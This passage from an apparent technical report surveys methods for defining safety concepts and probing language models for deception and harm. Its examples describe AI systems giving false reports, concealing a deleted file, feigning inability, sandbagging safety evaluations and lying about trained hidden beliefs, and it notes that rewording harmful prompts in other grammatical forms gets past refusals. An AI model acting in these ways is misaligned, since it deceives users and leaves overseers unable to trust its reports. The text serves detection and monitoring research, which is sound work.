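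The categories in either list may not match the concepts a model represents. For example, AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes fraud, vandalism, labour trafficking and hacking. A model may well represent each of these without having a single direction that tracks all of them and nothing else. The topic of a response also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Under AILuminate's rules, a response may describe a violent crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse one. A probe that detects the topic of violence would therefore flag many acceptable responses.

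Some of the categories would also be poor substitutes for deception. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, AILuminate's annotators pass a response if it contains a disclaimer and fail it if it doesn't, whether or not the advice is true.

The EU code comes closer to describing the model itself. It lists capabilities, such as being able to deceive, separately from propensities, such as tending to use that ability harmfully. These still describe behaviour, so a developer has to translate them into properties of particular situations. "Loss of control" might become "the assistant is trying to prevent its own shutdown" and "the assistant treats the current task as a test". Concepts can also come from developers' internal lists, such as the concepts Anthropic monitors before a release.

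### Drawing concepts from data

A developer can also extract concepts from examples. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, did this with BeaverTails, a public data set of prompts and responses with safety labels:

1. They asked GPT-4o to list every word and phrase in each text that was relevant to its safety.
2. An embedding model, which represents similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, converted each phrase $i$ into a vector $v_i$. They removed near-duplicates, meaning phrases whose cosine similarity $\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$ was above 0.8.
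3. They grouped the remaining phrases into clusters, and GPT-4o named each cluster. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition".

The resulting vocabulary had 483 concepts. Each text was labeled with the concepts whose embeddings were closest to its own, about ten on average.

The vocabulary is much more detailed than a list of 12 hazards, but it is uneven. It contains "explosives and explosive devices" and "human trafficking", but also "pet care" and "adjectives". Some near-duplicates remain, such as "weapons" and "weaponry" or "disease" and "diseases", perhaps because the pruning came before GPT-4o named the clusters.

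The method has a more serious problem with deception. Its labels record what is present in a text, and Oesterling and colleagues deliberately excluded concepts defined by an absence, so it can miss deception by omission. If an assistant deletes files and then reports only "I renamed six files", the report does not resemble the word "dishonesty". For a later analysis of conversations, the researchers combined categories from existing taxonomies with concepts that describe conduct, such as "model: feigning ignorance", and had a language model apply the labels. This approach produced only 54 concepts, but it is better suited to finding concealment.

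### Splitting deception into five concepts

Oesterling and colleagues recommend concepts that are specific to the task, broad enough to cover all the cases and detailed enough that people will not dispute them. "Deception" is not detailed enough, while "the assistant conceals the deletion of a spreadsheet" is so narrow that a probe might detect spreadsheets rather than concealment. The table below splits deception into five concepts between these extremes. The "record" is everything the model could read before its reply, including logs, tool descriptions and its own working notes. A near miss resembles a positive example but does not meet the definition. The two examples in each contrast pair have the same reply but different records.

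| Concept | Definition | Positive | Near miss | Contrast pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | The assistant states something about the task that its record contradicts | The log shows three failed tests, and the assistant says that all 12 passed | The log is wrong, and the assistant repeats it | "All 12 tests passed", after a log with 9 passes or 12 |
| Concealed action | The assistant's report leaves out an action that the user would want to know about | It deletes a budget by mistake and reports only that it renamed six files | It leaves out that it opened a file to read the title | "I renamed six files", after a log that also shows a deleted budget or an opened one |
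| Misleading framing | Every statement is true, but the wording implies a false answer to the user's question | Asked if the backups are safe, it says they ran every night, although none will open | It gives a short answer whose missing details would not change the conclusion | "The backup ran every night", after a log of unreadable or readable backups |
| Feigned inability | The assistant says it cannot do something that its record shows it can do | It has a working search tool and says it has no way to search the files | It declines to search and gives the real reason | "I have no way to search your files", after a tool list with or without a search tool |
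| False promise | The assistant promises something that its own plan rules out | Its notes say to skip the manual check, and it promises to check every entry | It plans the check, promises it and then runs out of time | "I will check every entry", after notes that skip the check or include it |

None of the definitions mentions intention, so a labeller can usually decide by comparing the reply with the record. But the definitions don't separate strategic deception from carelessness. A developer who needs that distinction could run the file task with and without a stated penalty for deletions, and see whether concealment is more common with the penalty.

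The concepts also overlap. The statement about the backups uses misleading framing and also leaves out an important fact. Labellers should mark every concept that applies, and the negative examples for each concept should include positive examples of the others. Otherwise, a probe for misleading framing might score highly just by detecting deception of any kind.

Splitting deception into five kinds gives each kind its own score but requires more trials. Bounding a failure rate at 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing all five kinds takes 1,495.

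### Writing contrast pairs

Both examples in each pair have the same reply, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising phrases in the reply. It could still rely on the record. For example, if a deleted file appears only in the examples of concealment, the probe may learn to detect deletions instead of concealment.

For false reports, the developer can prevent this by using four texts instead of two. The log records either success or failure, the reply claims either success or failure, and the report is false when they differ. Suppose a linear probe has access only to these two facts, coded as $r$ for the log and $s$ for the reply, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaving out the constant, its score is $ar + bs$. The two false reports score $a$ and $b$, and the two true ones score $0$ and $a + b$. If the four texts are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any $a$ and $b$. A probe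 that does much better must be using further information in the activations about whether the log and the reply match.

The same design is weaker for concealed actions. Concealment requires a deletion in the log and no mention of it in the reply. A linear probe can add these two signals and set a threshold that only their combination reaches, even if the model never relates them. Near misses help, such as a log with a deletion that the user requested and watched, followed by a reply that doesn't mention it.

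Language models can write contrast pairs quickly, but a person has to check them. Oesterling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make unsafe responses safe with minimal changes. It often replaced dangerous items with harmless ones or removed the names of chemicals. In one case, it left instructions for making a petrol bomb intact and added a note that the description was fictional. GPT-4o, which also labelled the responses, then changed the label from unsafe to safe. A probe trained on such pairs could learn to detect disclaimers. In another case, GPT-4o replaced a bomb sent by post with a gift but kept the advice on not getting caught, so the supposedly harmless text still reads like a plan to hide something.

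### Measuring whether labellers agree

Two people who apply the same definition will not always give the same label. The simplest measure is the share of examples on which they agree, but this can look high for a rare concept even when the labels are poor. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

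Suppose two people label 200 transcripts for concealment. Each marks 20 as positive, but only ten of these are the same. They agree on those ten and on 170 negatives, so $p_o = 0.90$. By chance they would agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$ of the transcripts, so kappa is only 0.44. Of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them marked as positive, they agree on a third. If each had marked half of the transcripts as positive, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. For more than two labellers, or when some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

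Annotators often disagree about safety labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails responses as safe or unsafe, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. To find out why annotators disagree, the researchers fitted a simple model for each annotator that predicts an "unsafe" label from the concepts in a text. To test this method, they instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference.

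They then applied the method to DICES, a data set in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, using the list of 54 concepts. They distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- *Mistakes about the task.* Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the model's response.
- *Unclear rules.* Some considered it unsafe for the model to change the subject instead of refusing, or to ask follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle either case.
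- *Different values.* Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to object when a model responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject.

Each source of disagreement needs a different response. Better instructions can fix mistakes about the task, and a more precise definition can fix unclear rules. Where people have different values, a majority vote produces a single label but hides the disagreement. The developer can instead keep the individual labels, or split the concept into narrower ones on which people with different values may still agree, such as "the assistant changes the subject" and "the assistant corrects the user". The differences between groups in DICES are descriptive, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using them to predict what any individual will think.

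Low agreement between labellers limits every later measurement. If two labellers each make independent errors on a fraction $e$ of the examples, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of them. An error rate of 10% gives 18% disagreement, which is within the range observed for the language models. A perfect probe tested against one such labeller, on equal numbers of positives and negatives, would have an accuracy of only 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. A developer could wrongly conclude that the model represents the concept poorly, or reject a good SAE feature. The count of test items that exercise the concept would also be unreliable.

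Annotators can agree almost perfectly and still produce bad labels, for example if they all misread the task and label the user's message instead of the model's response. The developer would then have an accurate probe for harmful requests and report it as a probe for harmful responses. It is sensible to have two people label about 50 examples independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the definition and then measure agreement on new examples. The EU code's glossary, in the text on the Future of Life Institute page, mentions blinding annotators and reporting their agreement as ways to avoid labelling bias. If developers reported agreement for each concept, readers could also see how high a score was possible.

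### The objection that a list reflects its authors

Coverage of a list of concepts may reflect the choices of whoever wrote the list more than it reflects the model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes an earlier version of the MLCommons taxonomy, which had 13 hazard categories and tests for only seven of them. The current version has 12 categories. A developer could report 100% coverage by covering every category in either version.

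Extracting concepts from data doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody chose the data and GPT-4o chose the phrases. Oesterling and colleagues tested their vocabulary on a second data set, WildGuardMix. They report little loss of accuracy in predicting labels assigned by language models, but accuracy in predicting the data sets' original labels fell from 90% to 76%. WildGuardMix may be harder to predict, or the vocabulary may lack concepts that matter there.

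One reply is that a written list makes omissions easier to find. If a developer publishes five definitions of deception, an outsider can point out that none covers misleading an evaluator. The outsider has much less to criticise if the developer says only "we checked for deception". This reply is convincing only if the developer publishes the definitions and adds concepts when somebody finds a gap.

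Another is to have several groups write lists separately and compare them. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the groups list $n_1$ and $n_2$ concepts and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

If two groups list 30 concepts each and have 20 in common, the estimated total is 45. The groups have named 40 between them, which suggests that about five are missing. The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every concept is equally easy to think of. Safety researchers who have read the same papers will tend to think of the same concepts, so the true number missing is probably higher. The estimate is therefore more useful for warning that a list is incomplete than for proving that it is complete. Using lists from people with different backgrounds, such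 as fraud investigators or auditors, should make the estimate more realistic, and methods that need no list can look for concepts that every group overlooked.

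## Testing whether the model itself represents a concept

Once a developer has a definition and a set of contrast pairs, they can test the model in four steps. They record the model's activations on the pairs, look for a direction that separates the two sides of the pairs, check that direction on texts from another source, and then change the activations along it to see whether behaviour changes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) followed these steps with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and high stakes (the model's actions could have serious consequences). For deception, three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples from the training source, but none scored above 0.706 on one of the other sources. Each step can produce a high score for reasons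 unrelated to the concept.

### Choosing the tokens

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio put each of 306 true statements into an assistant's reply twice. The system prompt, which gives the assistant its standing instructions, described the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. They cut the last five words of every statement, so that the reply could still end truthfully or falsely, and recorded activations only on the remaining words. If they had recorded activations on the system prompt too, a probe could have succeeded by recognising the word "deceptive".

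Leaving out the system prompt doesn't rule out this shortcut completely, because the activations on the statement can still carry a trace of the earlier word. The design comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reasoned that the difference between the two versions should capture the model's intention to finish the statement deceptively, but the same difference would appear if the activations only reflected which instruction came earlier.

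Evidence of high stakes may appear anywhere in a conversation, so Bajwa and Poesio used every word. They left out the markers between chat turns, which had made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal because they were identical in both classes.

### From token scores to a score for the text

A probe gives every token a score, and the developer has to combine these into one score for the text. Averaging worked best for detecting high stakes. On real conversations, the two averaging probes had AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.737, compared with about 0.69 for probes that used only the last token. For sycophancy, using the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.879, because the replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word. A developer who used the same method for both would have underestimated how well the model represents one of the two concepts.

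Averaging can also discard useful evidence. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that the reliable signal for a concept is concentrated in a few tokens with extremely high scores. In one set of images, where each token is a patch, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it, even at the best layer. Yet most images with the concept had at least one patch above that level. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tried detecting concepts from the highest-scoring tokens alone. The table gives F1 scores for three text data sets. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive examples that the detector finds.

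| Data set | Last token | Average over tokens | Embedding of the whole text | Highest tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Including tokens beyond the top 5–10% of those that belong to the concept made detection worse. Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads both read and write along a concept's direction. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, such a head changes it to

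$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with the product $s_i s_j$. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more than the rest, and the gap at the top widens from layer to layer.

Relying on the highest-scoring tokens makes longer texts more likely to score high by accident. If 2% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold, independently of one another, then 11% of ordinary six-token texts and 69% of ordinary 58-token texts contain at least one such token. (Six and 58 are the median numbers of tokens that Bajwa and Poesio probed for deception and high stakes, respectively.) The developer should therefore set the threshold on whole texts of realistic length. None of the data sets in the study concerns deception, so it is also worth comparing the methods on validation texts for the concept being tested.

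### Fitting the direction

The simplest direction is the difference of means. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation on texts with the concept and $\mu^-$ the average on texts without it, then

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and the score of an activation $x$ is $d \cdot x$. With contrast pairs, whatever the two texts share cancels out. Anything else that differs on average between the classes, including vocabulary, stays in.

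The linear probe defined earlier, also called a logistic probe, gives each training text a probability $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the concept and 0 otherwise. The final term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could easily memorise its training texts, because a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can almost always separate 4,097 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Bajwa and Poesio had only about 490 training texts for deception. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence at all. There is no standard strength for the penalty. Bajwa and Poesio used $\lambda = 10$, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, while *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025),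 which took the same general approach, used 1,000.

The two methods can find different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, $c + n$ and $n$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2. The class averages differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Its scores include the noise from $n$, which limits its AUROC to 0.76. A logistic probe can find $(1, -1)$, which cancels the noise and has an AUROC of 1.0. But adding $(2, 0)$ to an activation turns the concept on without changing $n$, while adding $(1, -1)$ also changes $n$, so the probe's direction is less precise for changing behaviour even though it detects the concept better.

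For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic probes detected the concept best on data from other sources, while the difference of means had the larger effect when added to the activations. The order was reversed for sycophancy. They suspect that the template is partly responsible, because averaging over tokens diluted the signal from the one word that mattered.

### Choosing the layer

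Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, give a procedure for finding the layer and direction that best separate safe prompts from unsafe ones:

1. Take 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts. At every layer, compute the direction $w = S_W^{-1}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)$. This is the difference between the average unsafe and safe activations, adjusted by the matrix $S_W$, which measures how much activations vary within each class.
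2. Project another 100 prompts, half of them unsafe, onto each layer's direction and compute the AUROC.
3. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC and train a linear classifier on its activations.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining prompts, and repeat everything with four different splits of the data.

The matrix $S_W$ has no inverse here because there are fewer examples than entries in an activation. Software usually handles this by adding a small constant to the diagonal or using a pseudo-inverse, and a report should state which.

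The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.90 on prompts about finance, regulation and law. Scores dropped to the mid-0.70s on social media, and even the strongest models scored in the low to mid-0.70s on implicit hate speech. Despite the paper's title, Ermellino and colleagues computed a separate direction for each domain and language. Their results show that one direction works well within a domain, but not whether any single direction tracks harm in general.

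Evaluators should choose the layer on different texts from those used for the final score, because the highest score among many layers tends to overstate how well that layer performs. Small validation sets also make the choice unreliable. With 50 prompts in each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between layers is little evidence that one is better.

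In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the best layers for detection were 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, out of 32. But the deception scores were at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the training data gave little basis for choosing among them, and some may transfer to new data better than others. *Strategic Dishonesty* deals with this by choosing the layer on a separate data set. Steering worked best at different layers, which were 6 to 10 for sycophancy and high stakes. A developer who steers only at the detection layer may wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect.

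### Controls for chance and vocabulary

When a developer searches many layers, one may score well by chance. With 50 examples in each class, a useless probe scores 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.058, and the best of 32 independent layers would score about 0.62 on average. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, and the developer can estimate it well by shuffling the labels. This means randomly swapping the two labels within each pair, then repeating the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, for each of several hundred shuffles. If $k$ of $N$ shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$.

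Shuffling the labels cannot reveal a probe that relies on vocabulary, because the shuffled labels no longer match the vocabulary either. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a language model would not have learned to represent them, so a high score must come from the probe memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In the file-management example, the developer could assign a random label to each kind of file, such as budgets and photos. If the probe learns these labels as easily as it learns concealment, its success on concealment may come from memorising which files appeared in the positive examples.

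A text-only baseline tests for vocabulary more directly. The developer trains a classifier on the words alone, without activations, and compares it with the probe on the same test texts. If the two do equally well, the probe is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the vocabulary. The baseline depends on which words the classifier is given. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the statements are identical, so a classifier given only the statement would score exactly 0.5, while one given the system prompt would score close to 1. Reporting both scores shows where the labels could have leaked.

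A baseline can sometimes be calculated by hand. All of the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the honest ones in the training data, because the user was right. A probe that detects only agreement would rank each sycophantic reply above 71% of the honest ones and equal to the rest, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. The best probe scored 0.879 on arithmetic questions, the other source Bajwa and Poesio used. If the share of honest agreement is similar there, the probe may have learned little more than agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. To do so, they would need to compare sycophantic replies only with honest replies that agree with the user.

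### Testing on another source

Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two other data sets. Each of the 27 scenarios in AI Liar has two versions with the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt determines whether the answer is deceptive. The best probe scored 0.992. In the 371 Roleplaying scenarios, the background stays the same and the answers differ, and the best score was 0.706. The training pairs also differ only in the system prompt, so the high score on AI Liar may partly reflect this similarity. For a pre-release check, the second source should differ from the first both in subject and in how it makes a text deceptive.

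Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 0.964 on Roleplaying with a probe for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size a plausible explanation, but they did not test a larger model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that their deception probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason step by step.

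### Steering and removing the direction

A probe that passes these tests shows that the concept is accessible, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model reads or writes. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one. They then measured two effects. To measure how steering affects the model's judgement, they asked it whether the assistant in an honest transcript was being deceptive, and calculated the normalised indirect effect:

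$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD$ is the probability of answering "yes" minus the probability of answering "no". $PD^-$ is its average for honest transcripts, $PD^+$ for deceptive ones, and $PD^-_*$ for honest transcripts under steering. A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model judged the honest transcripts as it normally judges deceptive ones. To measure behaviour, another model rated the replies that the model itself wrote under steering from 1 to 10.

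The two measures often disagreed. Steering with the difference of means for high stakes at a coefficient of 2 gave an NIE of 1.34 on real conversations, but raised the average rating of the replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the ratings on data from other sources never moved by more than 1.4 points. Steering therefore changed how the model judged a transcript much more than how it behaved. For sycophancy, a coefficient of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to more than 9, but lowered the coherence ratings to 2.88 on the training source and 4.17 on the other. A high rating for nearly incoherent text is weak evidence, especially since Bajwa and Poesio did not check the ratings against human judgement.

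Any large enough change to the activations may alter behaviour, so steering needs a control too. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) raised the activity of an SAE feature associated with commands in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The model then refused every harmful request in the test that it had previously answered. Raising three randomly chosen features by the same amount made it refuse 18% of those requests on average, so part of the effect had nothing to do with commands.

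Ablation removes a direction instead of adding it. If $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

A model that behaves as before after a direction is removed can still be using the concept, because other directions may carry the same information. Boxo and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated the process. They found 20 directions that encode deception in one model and nearly 100 in two others. Some of these may track things that merely accompany deception in the data, but the result still makes removing a single direction a weak test of whether the model uses the concept.

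Removing every linear direction for a concept may still not erase it. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether methods that claim to erase harmfulness do so. It builds on an earlier result that a linear map $P$ leaves nothing for a linear probe to find if $P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = 0$, where $z$ is the label. Nonlinear information can survive. In the four-text design for false reports, neither the outcome in the log nor the outcome in the reply correlates with whether the report is false. If the activations encoded only those two outcomes, linear erasure would change nothing, and comparing the outcomes would still identify every false report.

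Yang and colleagues observed a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in the models' activations, and found that existing methods often failed on disguised harmful requests. They also offer a proof that, in the non-linear case, erasing a concept perfectly always distorts the activations more than replacing them all with a constant. This is too strong as stated, because if one entry of the activations encodes harm and an independent entry encodes the language of the text, replacing the harm entry with its average erases harm and leaves language intact. The later conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes perfect erasure as infeasible in general. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a harmfulness direction can work on familiar prompts and still miss part of what the model represents about harm.

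The proposed remedy, COCA, trains the model to write down any harmful concepts in a request before it responds. This reportedly simplifies the boundary and makes linear erasure more effective. Because COCA changes the model, its success provides little evidence about the original model, and a developer who used it would have to repeat the concept check afterwards.

### How well deception probes transfer

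Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a model that conceals insider trading and on one that deliberately underperforms in safety evaluations. They reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%. If deception is rare, even a false positive rate of 1% could mean that most alarms are false, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

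Cooney and colleagues also tested four detectors on models that had learned to lie in training. They trained 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, an open model. Some, for example, assumed that the user was female and acted on this, but denied it when asked. The researchers took the denials to be lies because the models mentioned the hidden belief in their written reasoning. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, for which 0.5 is chance.

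| Detector | Trained lying: median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

When prompts instructed the original Qwen models to lie, the first three detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85. The detector that reads written reasoning had an advantage on the trained models, because the researchers had selected those models for stating their beliefs in their reasoning. The researchers also prompted untrained models to hold the same hidden belief about the user's gender. The probe based on "Did you lie?" did well on these, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training. The other two also failed on the prompted models, possibly because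 of the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

Results were similar on *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues describe these types of detector as scoring close to chance on it in many settings. Poor labels may explain some of the failures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be reacting to the name without trying to mislead anyone. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. In one such test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as a secret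 agent and described its own posture and gaze, as if writing a story. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

These doubts apply to high scores as well as low ones. A probe trained on roleplay could score well by detecting fiction. Smith and colleagues recommend changing details of a scenario to see how the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs. They accept the model's written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, but warn that using it would mean labelling any deception the model doesn't write down as honest.

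In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to get better labels by asking a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and having GPT-5 review the cases where the answers conflicted. The review changed about 25% of the labels. They then trained models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. Unlike probing, this changes the model's weights, but it has the same problem of transfer. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70–0.75 on others. Detectors transferred between two tasks in which the model feigned inability, but hardly at all from factual lies to roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned surface patterns such as denials of ability.

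The five narrower deception concepts are worth testing separately, since a probe that detects false reports may well miss feigned inability. More varied test data is also needed. After a lie-detection contest, the research group EleutherAI observed that many of the lies could be caught by checking facts, without understanding the model's goals. Concealed actions and misleading framing are harder to catch that way.

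### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that is harmless. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If a developer labels prompts by whether the model refused them, the resulting probe may detect refusal instead of harmfulness. It would then be of little use in the cases that matter most, where the model recognises harm and complies.

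Klerings and colleagues tested this by rewriting 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, all originally commands, in seven other grammatical forms. The harmless prompts covered similar subjects, so vocabulary alone was a poor guide. Using a method from Zhao and colleagues, they averaged the activations over all tokens and scored each prompt at every layer by

$$\cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{benign}})$$

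where the two $\mu$ are the average activations for each class and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. They averaged the scores over layers and classified a prompt as harmful if the result was at least zero.

The probe, trained only on commands, was about 70% accurate on every grammatical form. But across 16 models, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts rose by 15 to 71 percentage points from commands to the worst other form. The small changes in the probe's accuracy are far from enough to explain such large changes in refusal. However, 70% is not a high score, and with about 60 held-out prompts in each form, its standard error is about six points, so harm recognition could have weakened slightly without anyone noticing. Training on more varied grammar reduced the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, which also suggests that the models had linked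 refusal to the form of a request.

### Differences between languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for SAE features that predict harmful responses in three models and eight languages. The layer with the strongest signal varied considerably:

| Language of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
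| English | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| German | 28 | 23 | 39 |
| Arabic | 27 | 24 | 34 |

A developer who chose layer 19 of Llama based on English prompts might miss a signal that peaks at layer 28 in German. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the safety features pointed in similar directions to the features that identify the language, and changing the safety features sometimes changed the language of the reply. In Gemma, the two kinds of features were largely separate.

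The labels in this study record whether the model's response was harmful, so the features may reflect compliance more than recognition of harm. Either way, both classes should contain the same mixture of languages, since a probe trained on mostly English harmful prompts and mostly German harmless ones could detect English instead of harm. Scoring each language separately then shows whether the layer and direction work in all of them.

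### Reading a null result

If a linear probe for concealment scores 0.5, the developer should first calculate how uncertain the score is. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.61, so there may still be a weak signal. With 500 of each, it runs from 0.46 to 0.54. Even a narrow interval around 0.5 has several possible causes, which different tests help to separate.

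| Possible cause | Further test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the procedure | Run it on a property the model certainly represents, such as the language of a text | The probe fails there too |
| Too few training texts | Train on increasing numbers of texts | The score is still rising at the largest number |
| Bad labels | Have other people relabel a sample, and run the same texts through a larger model | The labellers disagree, and the probe also fails on the larger model |
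| Wrong layer or tokens | Try every layer, with several ways of combining tokens | Some combination succeeds, and succeeds again on new texts |
| Non-linear representation | Train a small neural network as the probe, and give it a control task | It succeeds on the concept but not on the control task |
| The model lacks the concept | Ask the model to classify the texts | It cannot, and none of the other tests explains the result |

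Success on a larger model is particularly informative because it shows that the labels and procedure can detect the concept in at least one model. If a probe performs at chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but works on a larger one from the same family, the small model probably lacks the concept or represents it in a form that is harder to detect.

Success with a non-linear probe is harder to interpret, because a small neural network used as a probe can compare the outcomes in the log and the reply even if the model never did. When only the non-linear probe succeeds, the developer should state that the model represents the facts needed to recognise a false report, but that the test does not show whether it recognises one.

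If the model classifies the texts correctly when asked, the information must be available after it reads the question, even if no probe finds it before then. The developer can add a question such as "Did the assistant leave anything out?" to each text and probe the activations on the tokens after it. A probe that works only there could still be useful in an audit, where somebody can ask the question, but a monitor that reads ordinary conversations without the question would miss the concept.

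In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's activations over typical examples of care and of harm, and compared the two averages. The cosine similarity was positive in 18 of 23 models, which they interpret as a failure to separate the two concepts. But averages can point in similar directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the sign of the second entry distinguishes them perfectly. Care and harm may share a large component because both concern people's welfare.

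They also trained linear probes to predict people's judgements of how typical an action is of each moral category. For care and harm, the best probe explained 34% of the variance. Each judgement came from a single annotator, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining variance reflects disagreement between people. Ermellino and colleagues' high scores on unsafe prompts make it unlikely that models have no representation of harm. More plausibly, models represent fine gradations of everyday wrongdoing poorly, or in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

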